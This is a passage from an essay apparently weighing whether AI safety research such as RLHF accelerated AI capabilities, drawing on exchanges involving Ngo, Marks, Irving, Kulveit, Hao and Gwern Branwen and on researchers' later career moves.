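Marks disagreed with Ngo more broadly. He said that when he read through Christiano's choices, he kept thinking he would have done the same. He thinks progress on alignment almost inevitably makes AI easier to sell, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment problems. Showing that RLHF had this effect is therefore not enough to show that it was a mistake, and he asked Ngo for a more careful account of the benefits. Marks leads a team that does similar research, and acknowledged that he was exactly the kind of person Ngo wanted to persuade.

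Ngo replied that each argument can look solid on its own while the whole situation is "nuts". He compared it to the years before the First World War, when each country's leaders could give sensible reasons for building up their own forces. Marks suggested that some safety researchers are more like engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that this also makes their army more effective. Ngo liked the comparison and extended it to weapons so precise that they attract hundreds of billions of dollars in new military investment.

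Another commenter objected that the people Ngo criticizes never denied that they might speed up AI, but thought other benefits could outweigh the harm. Showing that they reasoned badly by their own standards would therefore, in the commenter's view, require comparing the two. Ngo admitted that he did not feel able to make that comparison. He proposed instead that people treat any appeal to hard-to-evaluate counterfactuals as rationalization unless the person making it has shown a lot of integrity, for instance by criticizing an employer. The commenter preferred a community in which people try to reason about consequences, even if they sometimes fool themselves.

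Ngo's rule would reduce self-deception, but following it means judging the person who makes an argument instead of the argument itself. It would also rule out many claims that RLHF did harm, since those depend on the same counterfactuals.

People's later careers give some further evidence. The commenter noted that Christiano and Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, both left OpenAI for a small theoretical research organization, which is surprising if they mainly wanted influence and prestige. Ngo answered that people often choose a prestigious employer first and then do what their colleagues approve of. He added that they gain less from staying after a few years, so leaving is weak evidence of why they joined.

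Irving moved to AISI, a British government institute that studies AI risks, in April 2024. In an essay about the change, he wrote that technical safety work in laboratories both improves safety and speeds up AI. He had hoped the benefits would outweigh the risks and still believes this reasoning often holds, but he found it "uneasy to live in day to day". He said it was a relief to do work he was confident was good overall. He told TIME that even laboratories that want to put safety ahead of economic pressure cannot easily do so.

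Irving's essay is evidence against simple bad faith, because he describes weighing the harm and remaining uncomfortable with the answer. It does not show how clearly he saw the trade-off in 2018, or whether his discomfort changed what he worked on. By 2026, when 80,000 Hours interviewed him for its podcast, he had returned to research as chief scientist of Resolution, a new organization that works on aligning superintelligence.

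### If safety researchers had stayed away

Jan Kulveit, who works with the Prague research group Alignment of Complex Systems, argued that nobody gets credit for steps they did not take. He recalled that in early 2023 the group discussed giving language models space to think and building software that would let them act as agents. These looked like easy ways to make AI more capable, so the group published nothing about them and worked on theory. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money.

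Withholding research may also achieve little. The researcher from OpenAI's reinforcement learning team urged EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, not to publicize that models could be made to reason step by step. The technique became standard anyway, and he is not sure that keeping quiet made any difference.

Hao argues that nothing about OpenAI's path was inevitable, and that the race to build enormous models could only have started there. Ngo thinks she underestimates how much cheaper computing was becoming, which would eventually have let others build large language models too. Both had unusual access to people at OpenAI, but they could not learn from them what Google would have done if OpenAI had not existed.

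One commenter thought the world would have been worse off if safety researchers had kept away. In the commenter's view, Google, Facebook and the universities would still have improved AI, though more slowly, but the heads of the leading laboratories would not have spent years warning the public that their technology might be dangerous. Without those warnings, people who now campaign for a pause would have looked like complete outsiders. Ngo replied that what laboratories say about risk is weak evidence of how they will behave.

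In *Is OpenAI OK?*, an essay begun in 2024 after Sutskever left OpenAI, Gwern Branwen argued that if safety research really drove advances such as RLHF, a company that wants more capable AI should hire safety researchers, and one that pushes them out is eating its "seed-corn". Branwen expected that such a company could look healthy for years, with better products and higher revenue, before it missed the next important idea.

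This is one of the few arguments in the dispute that leads to a prediction, but it is hard to test. Branwen credited OpenAI's early success to researchers with good taste, including Radford and Sutskever as well as Christiano and Amodei. If the company had slowed down after they left, the cause could have been the loss of talented people in general. OpenAI's later success with reasoning models does not refute Branwen either, since Pachocki dates the first convincing results to mid-2023, before the superalignment team broke up. Many of those who left joined or founded competitors, so a loss for OpenAI need not have slowed AI as a whole.
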